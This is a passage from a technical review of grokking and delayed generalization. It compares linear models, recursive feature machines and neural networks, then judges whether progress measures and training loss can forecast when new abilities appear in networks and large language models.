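| Model | Test performance before the rise in accuracy | Do the features change? | Can the delay be computed in advance? |
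|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression without weight decay (Levi and colleagues) | Loss falls slowly from the start | No | Yes, from d/n and the learning rate |
| Linear regression with weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | Loss falls slowly after the training data are fitted | No | Yes, approximately, from the learning rate, weight decay and starting weights |
| Linear classifier (Vedantam and colleagues) | Accuracy near the boundary falls, then recovers | No | Only a lower bound, which depends on the training points nearest the boundary |
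| RFM on modular arithmetic | Loss is flat for about eight iterations, then falls steeply | Yes | No known formula; running the algorithm gives the answer |

A slow exponential fall can look flat on a plot. With η = λ = 0.01, the part of the test loss that comes from unconstrained weights falls by only about 2% in 100 updates. The percentage fall per step makes it easier to tell such a fall from a sharp transition. In Levi and colleagues' model, the test loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, and the fast ones die out first, so the percentage fall per step never increases. The RFM's test loss hardly changes at first and then drops within a few iterations, so its percentage fall per step grows.

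Slowly changing weights cannot explain the RFM's plateau either, because an RFM discards its weights after every iteration. Its test loss stays high because even the exact fit with the current features predicts the test data poorly. The linear models show that late generalization and a jump in accuracy do not require feature learning, but they do not reproduce the RFM's sudden drop in test loss.

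### Telling the two mechanisms apart

The timing of generalization is weak evidence about its cause, since a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) can occur with or without feature learning. Grokking without weight decay doesn't show that feature learning is the cause either, because Levi and colleagues' linear model also groks without weight decay.

A more direct test is to keep the features fixed by training the network's kernel approximation, which uses the neural tangent kernel at the starting weights, on the same training set. If the approximation also generalizes late, feature learning is not needed to explain the delay. If it fails at every reasonable strength of weight decay while the full network succeeds, the network's features probably had to change. Kumar and colleagues note that a fixed kernel needs on the order of Dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in D coordinates, so late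 generalization from far fewer examples also suggests feature learning.

The train-only refit can also distinguish the two explanations. In linear regression with weight decay, the starting features are already good enough, and gradient descent is only slow to find the right weights. A refit at the first step, with the same penalty, would give the final test error, and later refits would not improve on it. If the features limit the model, the refits should start out poor and improve during training.

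A changing AGOP is not proof of feature learning in a network trained by gradient descent. In a linear model with one output, the AGOP is θθᵀ, so it changes whenever the weights do, even though the features are fixed. The neural tangent kernel is a better check because it stays constant in a linear model. In the networks that Pracher and colleagues analyze, however, weight decay alone shrinks the whole kernel, so an experimenter should rescale the kernel to a constant size before looking for changes in its structure.

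Kim proposes a test that multiplies by 10 the part of the weights that affects new predictions but not training predictions. The training predictions stay the same, but without momentum the delay should grow by log(10)/(ηλ), or about 23,000 updates for η = λ = 0.01. Kim confirmed the predicted shift in a synthetic linear model. The test is only approximate in a neural network because the relevant directions in weight space change with the features.

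Both mechanisms may operate in the same run. When Kim trained a network on modular addition, the delay followed the (1 − β)/(ηλ) rule almost exactly, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes against a predicted 1. But Kim's theory does not explain how feature learning creates new directions that affect test predictions, and he reports that this omission made a measurable difference in the same experiment. A network could first learn the features it needs and then take many more updates to lose the weights that interfere with them.

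## Progress measures judged as forecasts

A forecast of generalization can be useful without identifying the cause. A measure that always reached a known value 1,000 steps before test accuracy jumped would be useful whether the network was learning features or losing weights that interfered with them. The common practice of stopping training when the loss on held-out examples no longer improves would end a run like the RFM's before its jump. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that no simple progress measure is available to someone who has neither the trained model nor some insight into its algorithm, but several other papers propose measures that require neither.

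### What a forecast needs

A warning that a model's test accuracy is about to jump should rely on a measure available during the run and a threshold chosen in advance. It should include a time frame, such as "within 2,000 steps", and work on runs, and preferably tasks, that weren't used to choose the threshold.

The researcher also needs to count false alarms, which requires runs that never generalize. Suppose 10 out of 100 runs generalize, and the alarm goes off in 9 of those 10 and in 9 of the other 90. It catches 90% of the jumps and stays silent in 90% of the failures, but 9 of the 18 alarms, or half, are false. A study in which every run generalizes cannot reveal this problem, because a jump eventually follows every alarm.

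A useful forecast must also be more accurate than a guess made without measuring the current run. If earlier runs with the same settings took about 14,000 steps to generalize, we can guess that the next run will too. Pracher and colleagues tested a rule that the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). Once a few completed runs have fixed the constant, this rule extends such guesses to new settings.

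### What each measure requires

Every measure below uses the training data, the current model or the record of the run so far. They differ in what else they need:

| Measure | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Circulant deviation | The known solution, including the rearrangement for multiplication and division |
| Fourier fraction, Gini coefficient of the weights | The known solution |
| Loss with only the key frequencies | The known solution, and the finished model to identify the key frequencies |
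| AGOP alignment | The finished model |
| Test loss, accuracy of the train-only refit | Labelled test examples |
| Gap in kernel alignment (how much better the features match the labels on training examples than on test examples) | Labelled test examples |
| Critical dimension (how robustly the features separate the classes) | Nothing |
| Spectral entropy (how evenly a network's activity spreads over different directions) | Nothing to compute it, but completed runs to set a threshold |
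| Effective feature count | A second network that extracts the features |
| Local learning coefficient (an estimate of the model's complexity) | Nothing |
| Number of sudden changes in class separation | The rest of the run, to complete the count |
| Early oscillations in the training loss | Nothing |

Knowing the solution to a task is a weaker requirement than having the finished model, because once researchers have worked out how one model adds, they can compute circulant deviation during every later run on that task. The measure is unavailable only for tasks whose solution nobody has worked out yet.

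AGOP alignment is harder to carry over. The final AGOP of an earlier run could serve as the reference, but the stripe heights depend on which pairs are in the training set, so two successful runs with different training sets can have quite different off-diagonal blocks.

### Why a straight line is not enough

In an RFM, circulant deviation and AGOP alignment improve almost linearly while the test loss is flat. It is easy to extend a straight line, but this gives a date only if one knows at what value accuracy will jump. Suppose, for illustration, that circulant deviation starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.05 per iteration. If accuracy jumps when the deviation reaches D*, the jump comes at iteration:

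t = (0.95 − D*) / 0.05

| Value at which accuracy jumps (D*) | Iteration of the jump |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 17 |

After five iterations, the deviation is 0.70 in all three cases, so the measurements so far cannot distinguish them. One could estimate D* from completed runs and test it on new ones, but Mallinar and colleagues did not try to forecast this way. They also describe progress as nearly linear only at first, so extending the line could give the wrong time even if D* were known.

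Both measures are also prone to false alarms. RFMs trained on Tomàs and colleagues' symmetric splits learned single-stripe blocks, which should have a circulant deviation close to zero, but those models had 0% test accuracy. AGOP alignment compares the current features with those at the end of the same run, so it reaches 1 in every run, including runs that never generalize.

### Representation and readout

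Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, look for measures that work on many tasks and in different kinds of network. They divide a network into two parts. The encoder, φ, is everything before the last layer, and it turns an input x into a list of numbers called its representation. The readout, W, is the last layer, which turns the representation into a score for each answer:

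f(x) = Wφ(x)

A network can fail on test examples because its representation is poor or because its readout makes bad use of a good one. Chou and colleagues use several measures to tell these problems apart:

- The critical dimension measures how well the encoder separates the classes. To find it, group the representations by their correct answers and project them onto a few randomly chosen directions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions at which linear boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower number means that the separation is more robust.
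- A linear probe, which works like the train-only refit, shows whether the network's own readout is at fault.
- Kernel alignment compares the similarity between representations with the labels, using the part of the neural tangent kernel that belongs to the last layer. If alignment is much higher on training examples than on test examples, updates to the readout favor the training set.

The experiments used fully connected networks and transformers trained on modular addition, the composition of permutations and sparse parity. In every combination tested, the critical dimension fell gradually and began to fall before test accuracy rose. Before that rise, it had completed roughly 20–80% of its total fall on training examples and 5–50% on test examples. The gap in kernel alignment was typically largest after the network had fitted its training data but before test accuracy began to rise, then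 shrank. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

These results support the view that networks improve their features throughout the plateau, and they count against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account. They are much less useful for predicting when the jump will occur. If 20% of the fall comes before the jump on one task and 80% on another, no single percentage marks the start of the jump. The percentages also depend on the total fall, which nobody knows until training ends. Chou and colleagues call their measures diagnostic and do not propose a threshold for predicting the jump.

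More detailed measures of the same representations carry over even less well between kinds of network. One, center alignment, describes how similar the average representations of different classes are, and another, axis alignment, compares the directions in which the classes vary. In the fully connected networks, center alignment rose and axis alignment fell, while the opposite happened in the transformers. An alarm based on either measure and tuned on one kind of network would be set to detect the wrong change in the other.

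Even the critical dimension can move in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues induced grokking on handwritten digits by using unusually large starting weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. When Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment, the critical dimension rose before test accuracy improved, and the linear probe became less accurate. The representation was getting worse, and someone waiting for the critical dimension to fall would have missed the late improvement. Without the large starting weights and small training set, both the delay in test accuracy and the signs of a worsening representation disappeared. Chou and colleagues therefore call this case spurious grokking.

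### A threshold for spectral entropy

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* makes a more ambitious claim, that one number can predict how many steps remain before a network generalizes. Every 200 steps, the researchers recorded a network's representations of the same 512 training examples. They then calculated how much the representations varied along each of d independent directions. If pₖ is the share of the total variation along direction k, the normalized spectral entropy is:

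H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d

H is 1 if the variation is equal in every direction and 0 if it all lies along a single direction. These experiments have 128 directions, so an H of 0.78 corresponds to variation spread evenly over about 44 of them, and an H of 0.61 to about 19.

The main experiment used ten one-layer transformers, which learned to add modulo 97 from 20% of the table. They fitted the training data within about 500 steps but took 14,360 steps on average to reach 99% test accuracy, the paper's definition of generalization. Over that time, H fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61. The paper's main figures come from several different calculations:

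| Reported result | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.609 | The average H at the step when these ten runs generalized |
| Lead time of 1,020 steps | The average time from a fall in H of more than 0.05 within five measurements until generalization |
| Forecast error of 3–4% | The error one step before generalization |
| Advance warning of about 12,000 steps | The average time from the first forecast with an error below 20% until generalization |

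The paper states that H fell below 0.609 before generalization in every run, but its own figures contradict this. H ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 at generalization, so at least one network generalized while H was still well above 0.609. In five further runs with the same settings, three networks also generalized before H fell below 0.609.

The 1,020 steps come from the separate rule about a rapid fall in H, which gave an alarm before generalization in all ten runs. The lead time is measured to the point where test accuracy reaches 99%, so accuracy may already have been rising when the alarm went off. The paper does not compare the rule with an alarm based on test accuracy or test loss. On the composition of permutations, the rule gave an alarm in time in only five of ten runs. The researchers explain that these networks generalized too quickly for a rule that needs 1,000 steps of measurements.

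### How good are the entropy forecasts?

To predict the time of generalization, the researchers fitted a formula for the number of steps remaining:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The formula gives about 13,300 steps when H is 0.78, 4,700 when it is 0.70 and 1,300 when it is 0.65. To test it on runs it had not been fitted to, the researchers fitted it to nine of the ten runs, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for each run. The main text does not say whether they also recalculated the threshold of 0.609 without the held-out run. Leaving out one run would have changed the threshold by at most about 0.005, so this is a minor weakness.

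A bigger problem is that the low error rate applies only to the last moment before generalization. The error at that point averaged 3.2% in the test on new runs, and the paper gives 4.1% elsewhere. A prediction that the network would generalize by the next measurement would have been off by at most 200 steps, or about 1.4% of the average run.

The advance warning of 12,000 steps is also less impressive than it sounds. During a run, nobody can tell when the forecast error first drops below 20%, because calculating the error requires the true answer. In a typical run, the error first dropped below 20% after only about 2,000 steps, when H was probably still near its starting value. At that value, the formula gives an answer close to the average for all runs. In the five further runs, guessing without any measurement would have worked nearly as well. For three of the five, the median time of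 the other four runs was within 20% of the correct answer.

Over the whole plateau, the formula's errors had a standard deviation of about 3,000 steps. Judging by the confidence interval for the average time, the ten times themselves had a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps, so the formula appears to be somewhat better than always guessing the average. The researchers recommend allowing a margin of about 6,000 steps either way for each forecast.

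They also compared seven predictors of the remaining time. The distance of H from the threshold explained about 51% of the variation, while the size of the weights explained 7%. The comparison left out the test loss and the number of steps already taken. They represented the training loss by the share of training examples that the network got wrong, which is close to zero throughout the plateau, so the poor result of this measure is not evidence about the training loss itself.

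### False alarms and interventions

A low H does not guarantee generalization. In a fully connected network trained to add modulo 41, H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The researchers suggest that such networks are poorly suited to learning Fourier features. But Mallinar and colleagues trained fully connected networks that did learn modular addition, so a general forecasting measure would have to distinguish fully connected networks that learn the task from those that don't.

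The threshold also depends on the task. It was between 0.589 and 0.605 in separate runs on modular arithmetic, and 0.655 for the composition of permutations. The researchers propose finding it with a short pilot run on each new task. But the threshold is the value of H when a network generalizes, so the pilot run has to continue until the network generalizes.

To test whether falling entropy causes generalization, the researchers blended each example's representation with another's during training:

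new representation = 0.9 × own representation + 0.1 × another example's representation

All ten networks still generalized, but took about 5,000 steps longer on average (p = 0.044). In another version, the researchers also rescaled the weights to their usual size. The average delay was then about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 networks generalized within the 50,000 steps allowed. H did not reach the threshold in the two that failed, which is evidence for the measure.

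The delay is harder to attribute to entropy. If the other example is chosen at random, blending multiplies every variance by about 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), which leaves H unchanged because H depends only on the shares. Blending can therefore affect H only by changing how the network learns, and those changes might delay generalization for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rule out side effects such as altered gradients. They also report that blending kept H from falling below the threshold. If so, crossing the threshold is not necessary for generalization, since all ten networks still generalized.

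Some of the reported numbers also need checking. The paper gives the same average time (21,560 steps) and threshold (0.589) for multiplication and subtraction, which would be a surprising coincidence. The correlation it reports between H and the size of the weights, −0.248, lies outside the confidence interval given for it (−0.049 to 0.050).

### Counting features and sudden changes

Other measures change together with generalization but give no warning. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count the features that a network uses. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a larger dictionary. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is:

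F = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

Four equally active features give an F of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2.

Bereska and colleagues computed F for a network learning to add modulo 53. They also tracked the local learning coefficient, which estimates a model's complexity from how the loss changes around its current weights. The coefficient rose and then fell smoothly. F dropped sharply around the 60th pass through the training data, just as the network generalized.

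F therefore marked the transition as it happened but did not predict it. The local learning coefficient began to fall earlier, but using it to forecast the transition would require knowing the value at which the network generalizes. The two measures had a correlation of 0.908 even though one fell smoothly and the other abruptly, so a strong correlation over a whole run does not show that one measure can predict the timing of the other. A threshold for F would also be hard to apply in other studies because F depends on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues present the experiment as exploratory and do not claim that either measure gives advance warning.

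Another kind of measure predicts how well a model will perform, not when it will improve. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) took pretrained ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, with 18, 50 or 101 layers and trained them further on new sets of images. Every five passes through the data, he measured how well each block of layers separated the classes. He counted a "phase transition", a much smaller event than grokking, whenever the separation in any block changed by more than 5% of its initial value.

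Networks with more transitions tended to be less accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. The correlation was weaker on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and frost to the test images:

| Test images | Runs | Correlation of accuracy with transition count | Correlation of accuracy with number of layers | Correlation with transition count after allowing for architecture |
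|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | −0.84 | −0.93 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | −0.87 | −0.86 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 | −0.45 | −0.87 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 15 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 |

The last column shows whether the count is informative among networks with the same number of layers, and none of its correlations is statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer networks averaged 0.7 transitions and 85.5% accuracy, and the 101-layer networks averaged 8.7 transitions and 74.0% accuracy. The count may therefore indicate little more than the architecture, which is known before training starts.

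Jithendrakumar also tried a less strict adjustment, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly with the number of layers. After this adjustment, the correlation was significant on CIFAR-100 (−0.69) but not on the other three datasets. The count is also complete only when training ends, and by then test accuracy is easy to measure directly.

### The first 400 steps of the training loss

The earliest forecast would come from the beginning of the training-loss curve. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, noticed that the loss often oscillated in networks that later generalized. They proposed using these oscillations to decide which runs to continue, because searching for good settings takes a lot of compute when each run must last thousands of steps.

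They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and the composition of permutations, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each run, they removed the slow trend from the training loss over the first 400 steps and calculated the energy of the remaining oscillations. This energy is essentially the sum of the squared deviations from the trend, so it is close to zero for a smooth curve and increases with the size of the oscillations.

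In one of Notsawo and colleagues' examples on modular addition, the network fitted its training data in under 300 steps and generalized after about 7,000. A reliable signal from the first 400 steps would therefore give about 6,600 steps of warning. When they trained on half of the data, they saw a similar pattern in a map of oscillation energy across settings and a map of test accuracy after 10,000 steps.

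This comparison concerns whether a network will generalize by step 10,000, not when. It is also not a tested forecast, because Notsawo and colleagues do not set an energy level that separates the two groups or report how many new runs it would classify correctly. They also leave open whether more oscillation is evidence for or against generalization, writing that "either positive or negative correlation" could be informative.

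Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the chance of generalization, which may explain why the two maps are similar. Someone who knew these settings might predict the outcome equally well without looking at the loss. Higher learning rates increased the oscillations without directly leading to grokking. A better test would train many networks with identical settings and different random seeds and check whether the early oscillations predict which ones generalize.

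There is some reason to expect a signal. Notsawo and colleagues point out that if training took infinitely small steps, the gradient G and the curvature matrix H of the loss L (not the entropy H above) would determine how the loss changes:

dL/dt = −‖G‖²

d²L/dt² = 2GᵀHG

The shape of the loss curve contains some information about curvature, which helps determine when a network finds useful features in Montanari and Wang's model. But the loss cannot rise under these equations, so oscillations in real training must come from the finite step size or the optimizer.

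Tian and colleagues later saw slingshots both with and without grokking, which shows that an unstable training loss can be a false alarm. This evidence is discouraging, though it concerns a related signal and does not directly test the energy of the first 400 steps.

Notsawo and colleagues also found a rule that does predict timing. Across many runs, the number of steps to generalization followed

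steps = a × r^(−γ) + b,

where r is the fraction of the data used for training and a, γ and b are constants fitted to completed runs. They used the rule to decide when to give up on a network, allowing 1,000 steps beyond the predicted time. Like the rule based on learning rate and weight decay, it uses the settings and earlier runs, and nothing measured during the run itself.

An RFM's training loss has no oscillations to measure, but the shape of a neural network's loss curve could be informative even when its level is not. Notsawo and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they do not yet show that the early loss provides any information beyond what can be learned from the settings.

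## Training loss and new abilities in large language models

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, most of which it sees only once or a few times. Its training loss on new text is therefore close to its test loss on similar text, and the loss never reaches zero because text is not fully predictable. So the argument from the RFM, which improves while its training loss is exactly zero, does not apply here. But a new ability could still appear without a noticeable change in the training loss, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and a skill may affect only a small part of that text.

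Suppose a skill matters for 0.1% of tokens, and learning it cuts the cross-entropy on those tokens by 2 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). That is enough to raise the probability of the correct token from 10% to 74%, but the average loss falls by only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, for example from 2.200 to 2.198.

If a model learned 1,000 such skills at regular intervals, its average loss would fall by 2 nats in a nearly straight line, even if it learned each skill suddenly. The shape of the curve would not show when the model learned any one skill. The level of the loss could still show this if every model learned the skills in the same order, because the 400th skill would always arrive when the loss had fallen by 0.8 nats. Researchers could then use the loss to predict when a skill would appear, but they would first have to use earlier models to find the loss at which it appears.

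### A threshold at a loss of 2.2

The best-known evidence that training loss predicts when new abilities appear comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same text, tokenizer and architecture for all of them, and tested the models on 12 English and Chinese tasks.

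Models of different sizes had about the same scores when their pretraining loss was the same. On eight tasks, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, the MMLU and C-Eval exams and a set of math word problems given in two languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. This was true of all three models the researchers followed through training, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Another 28 models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens each, stayed close to chance on these four tasks.

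Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Performance on a task that requires such an ability stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, then improves as the loss falls further.

The threshold helps predict when the next model trained on the same text will start to improve at a task, but only if earlier models have learned that task. Otherwise, nobody knows the threshold. Du and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot predict all abilities by extrapolating from models with higher losses. They also warn that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text or with different tokenizers, so the threshold of 2.2 does not apply to models in general.

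After the threshold, scores climbed gradually as the loss fell, so this is not a sharp transition like the RFM's. The improvement still started late when the researchers used continuous metrics.

### Equal loss and equal ability

Later work has tested the relationship on more tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier study that had fitted task performance y to validation loss x (the loss on a separate set of text) with a formula of this type:

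y = a exp(cx) + b

Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the others, performance changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend, improved abruptly or got worse as the loss fell.

The choice of validation text also mattered. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on one of those collections. When they measured loss on computer code, one group appeared much better than the other at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, changing the validation text reversed which training collection looked better.

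These results are a serious problem for extrapolation, but weaker evidence against a link between loss and ability. A task with a threshold like the one for MMLU would count as irregular in this analysis, even though improvement would start at a specific loss. Some irregularities came from the choice of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but a clearer trend in another group with a wider range of losses.

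*LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that the loss on one set of text predicts the loss on another through a shifted power law (a power law after subtracting a constant from each loss), and that the curve depends mainly on the pretraining data. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this work when they assume that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities.

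They add that the abilities may be hard to predict, which is consistent with the discouraging results for 46 tasks that two of the same researchers also published. For example, two models with a loss of 2.0 might both score 40% on a test, even though nobody could have predicted that score from models with a loss of 2.3.

Loss predicts performance poorly when the training data differ. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on general web text. The average rank correlation with accuracy on six difficult benchmarks was only 0.36. The models also differed in their training after pretraining, so the result does not contradict the finding for models trained on the same text.

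### Forecasts within one training run

Studying a single training run avoids most of these differences, because the architecture and tokenizer stay the same. Patel and colleagues used saved checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks during the first 80,000 steps, then extended the curves to step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far.

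One curve predicted accuracy from the loss on web text and another from the number of training steps. A third used what the researchers call proxy metrics. To compute these, they gave the model a written solution to a problem and recorded how well it predicted each token, for example whether the right token was among its top five guesses. The table gives the error of each forecast in percentage points:

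| Benchmark | From loss | From training steps | From proxy metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.4 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| BoolQ | 11.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| SocialIQA | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Winogrande | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 13.1 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| ARC Easy | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.3 | 12.9 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 8.6 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| PIQA | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
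| Average | 5.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

On average, the training loss was no better a predictor than the number of training steps. The proxy metrics had less than half the error, probably because they measure the model's predictions on relevant text, so unrelated text dilutes them much less than it dilutes a general average.

The comparison favors the loss and the proxy metrics because their curves appear to use values measured at the final checkpoint, which someone making a real forecast would also have to predict. Patel and colleagues show separately that proxy metrics follow smooth curves that are easy to extend. The loss is also fairly predictable, but *Small-Scale Experiments* shows that predicting it can take a lot of work. For models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the researchers saw no usable trend in the loss when they tried 4 or 16 training settings per model size, and they needed 256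 for an accurate one. Even then, small errors grew when they extended the trend to larger models.

These forecasts are of final scores, so they do not test whether the loss can predict when an ability will first appear. The errors also come from one run of one model.

### Sudden changes in a smooth average

To look for changes that the average hides, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss in two ways. They followed it separately for each token, and they divided each token's change in loss between different directions of movement in the model's weights. For a direction b and an example x, the contribution between two checkpoints is approximately:

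(slope of the loss on x along b) × (movement of the weights along b)

The researchers added a correction for curvature. They chose directions in which the training loss curved most strongly at successive checkpoints, then grouped tokens whose contributions changed at similar times. This can reveal changes that cancel out in the total. For example, if movement in one direction cuts a token's loss by 0.10 while movement in another raises it by 0.08, the token's loss falls by only 0.02.

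They first tested the method on a small transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves produced groups that matched positions in the answer, such as the tens digit. The highest share of tokens requiring a carry in any of these groups was 51%. With the new method, the highest share was 97%. About 36% of the new groups changed abruptly after step 1,000, when the average loss had leveled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

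Comparing the highest shares somewhat favors the new method, because it regroups the tokens for every direction and so has more chances to find a group with many carries.

The researchers then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and found groups of tokens that matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. But when they grouped these tokens by ordinary loss, they saw abrupt changes only very early in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence of sudden changes along particular directions in the weights than of sudden jumps in what the model could do. The method also needs checkpoints from the whole run to choose the directions, so it can explain past changes but cannot predict future ones.

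In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural, or translating a word and then reversing its letters. For each task, they recorded when accuracy first passed a fixed level.

The models learned abilities in a similar order. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Tasks that combined two skills usually appeared after the skills themselves. The models came from four families with different training data, so the order does not depend entirely on the data.

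The loss could predict when skills appear only if models learn them in a shared order. Such an order may also explain why loss thresholds exist even though the average loss hides each new skill. It could be useful even without the loss, since the appearance of one skill would suggest that the next is coming. However, the order was consistent only when the researchers used a fixed accuracy level, not a percentage of each model's best score. They also counted only exact answers and did not measure how suddenly each skill appeared.

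Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks from tasks with similar internal representations, and explained 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. They computed each representation from prompts that the model answered correctly. The model therefore had to be able to do the task already, which limits the method's use for forecasting.

### Is there grokking in pretraining?

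Parts of pretraining might be cases of grokking, although pretraining as a whole is not, because a language model never fits all of its pretraining data. Du and colleagues suggest that a model may fit some patterns in its data, such as addition, while it still fits the data as a whole poorly.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such cases in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They grouped training texts by when they were memorized and test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, then paired training and test groups with similar content. In the four pairs of math groups they plotted, the training loss leveled off before test accuracy rose, a pattern they call "local grokking".

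Much of this pattern comes from how the researchers formed the groups. They selected texts whose training loss was flat after the chosen checkpoint and questions that the model began to get right at a particular checkpoint, so the flat loss and the rise in test accuracy were guaranteed. Only the order and length of the delay remain as evidence, and these depend on which groups the researchers paired. "Memorized" is also misleading, because a text's loss can become low and stable before the model has seen that text, which would count as generalization in the arithmetic experiments.

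Li and colleagues also propose measures of how the model processes its training data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. As training went on, similar texts followed more similar routes through the experts, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Across four subject areas, the correlations between these measures and test accuracy had absolute values of 0.92 to 0.99. The training loss should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy if it is a useful measure, but its correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.79.

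Each of these correlations uses at most ten checkpoints, all from after test accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Any number that changed steadily over the same period would correlate strongly with accuracy. The routing measures may help track progress, but the experiment doesn't test whether they can predict when accuracy will start to rise.

Another early change inside language models, a drop in the number of directions that their representations effectively use, is even less useful for predicting when abilities will appear. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) followed Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the number of directions fell by 50–90% within the first 256 training steps, then partly recovered. In the largest model, the drop came about 49,000 steps before the abilities appeared. But the low point came in the same early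 period for all seven benchmarks, so it cannot indicate which ability will appear first. The paper reports no precursors specific to these benchmarks.

Most of these results concern prediction, and even an accurate predictor would not show whether better features alone would produce a new ability. Unlike experiments with an RFM, observing a language model does not isolate the effect of its features. Between two checkpoints, every layer changes, the model trains on new text, and the learning rate usually changes too. Comparisons between finished models also involve differences in size and data.

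### An alarm with a measured warning time

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and compared the loss directly with a measure of the model's internal features. If "A B" appeared before and the model now sees "A", it should predict "B". Transformers usually do this with two parts. The previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head uses this record to find the earlier "A" and copy what followed.

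Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different random seeds on an artificial language with many repeated passages. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. He tested two alarms, one for when the training loss fell below 2.077 and one for when the score of the previous-token head reached 0.10:

| Alarm | Rank correlation with the time of induction | Median warning |
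|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |

Both alarms put the runs in nearly the same order, but the loss alarm gave almost no warning, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late. This happened even though Howe had chosen the loss threshold after seeing the results, to give it the best possible chance. A measure can therefore correlate highly with the time of a transition and still not be useful for forecasting it.

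Learning induction was also easier to detect from the loss here than it would be in ordinary pretraining, because repeated passages were common in the artificial language and the skill therefore had a large effect on the average loss. A skill that affected 0.1% of tokens would barely change the average.

Howe used the second alarm to make a forecast, predicting that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. He then tested this rule, unchanged, on 20 new runs. It was correct in all 10 runs with a wider network and fewer repetitions, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. Always guessing the middle of the original range could be wrong by up to 875 steps, so the forecast improves on guessing from earlier runs.

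The delay of 975 steps did not hold when Howe halved the learning rate, which made the gap between the alarm and induction 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule, which put induction at about 1.19 times the step number of the alarm, worked better and was correct in all five runs of another blind test.

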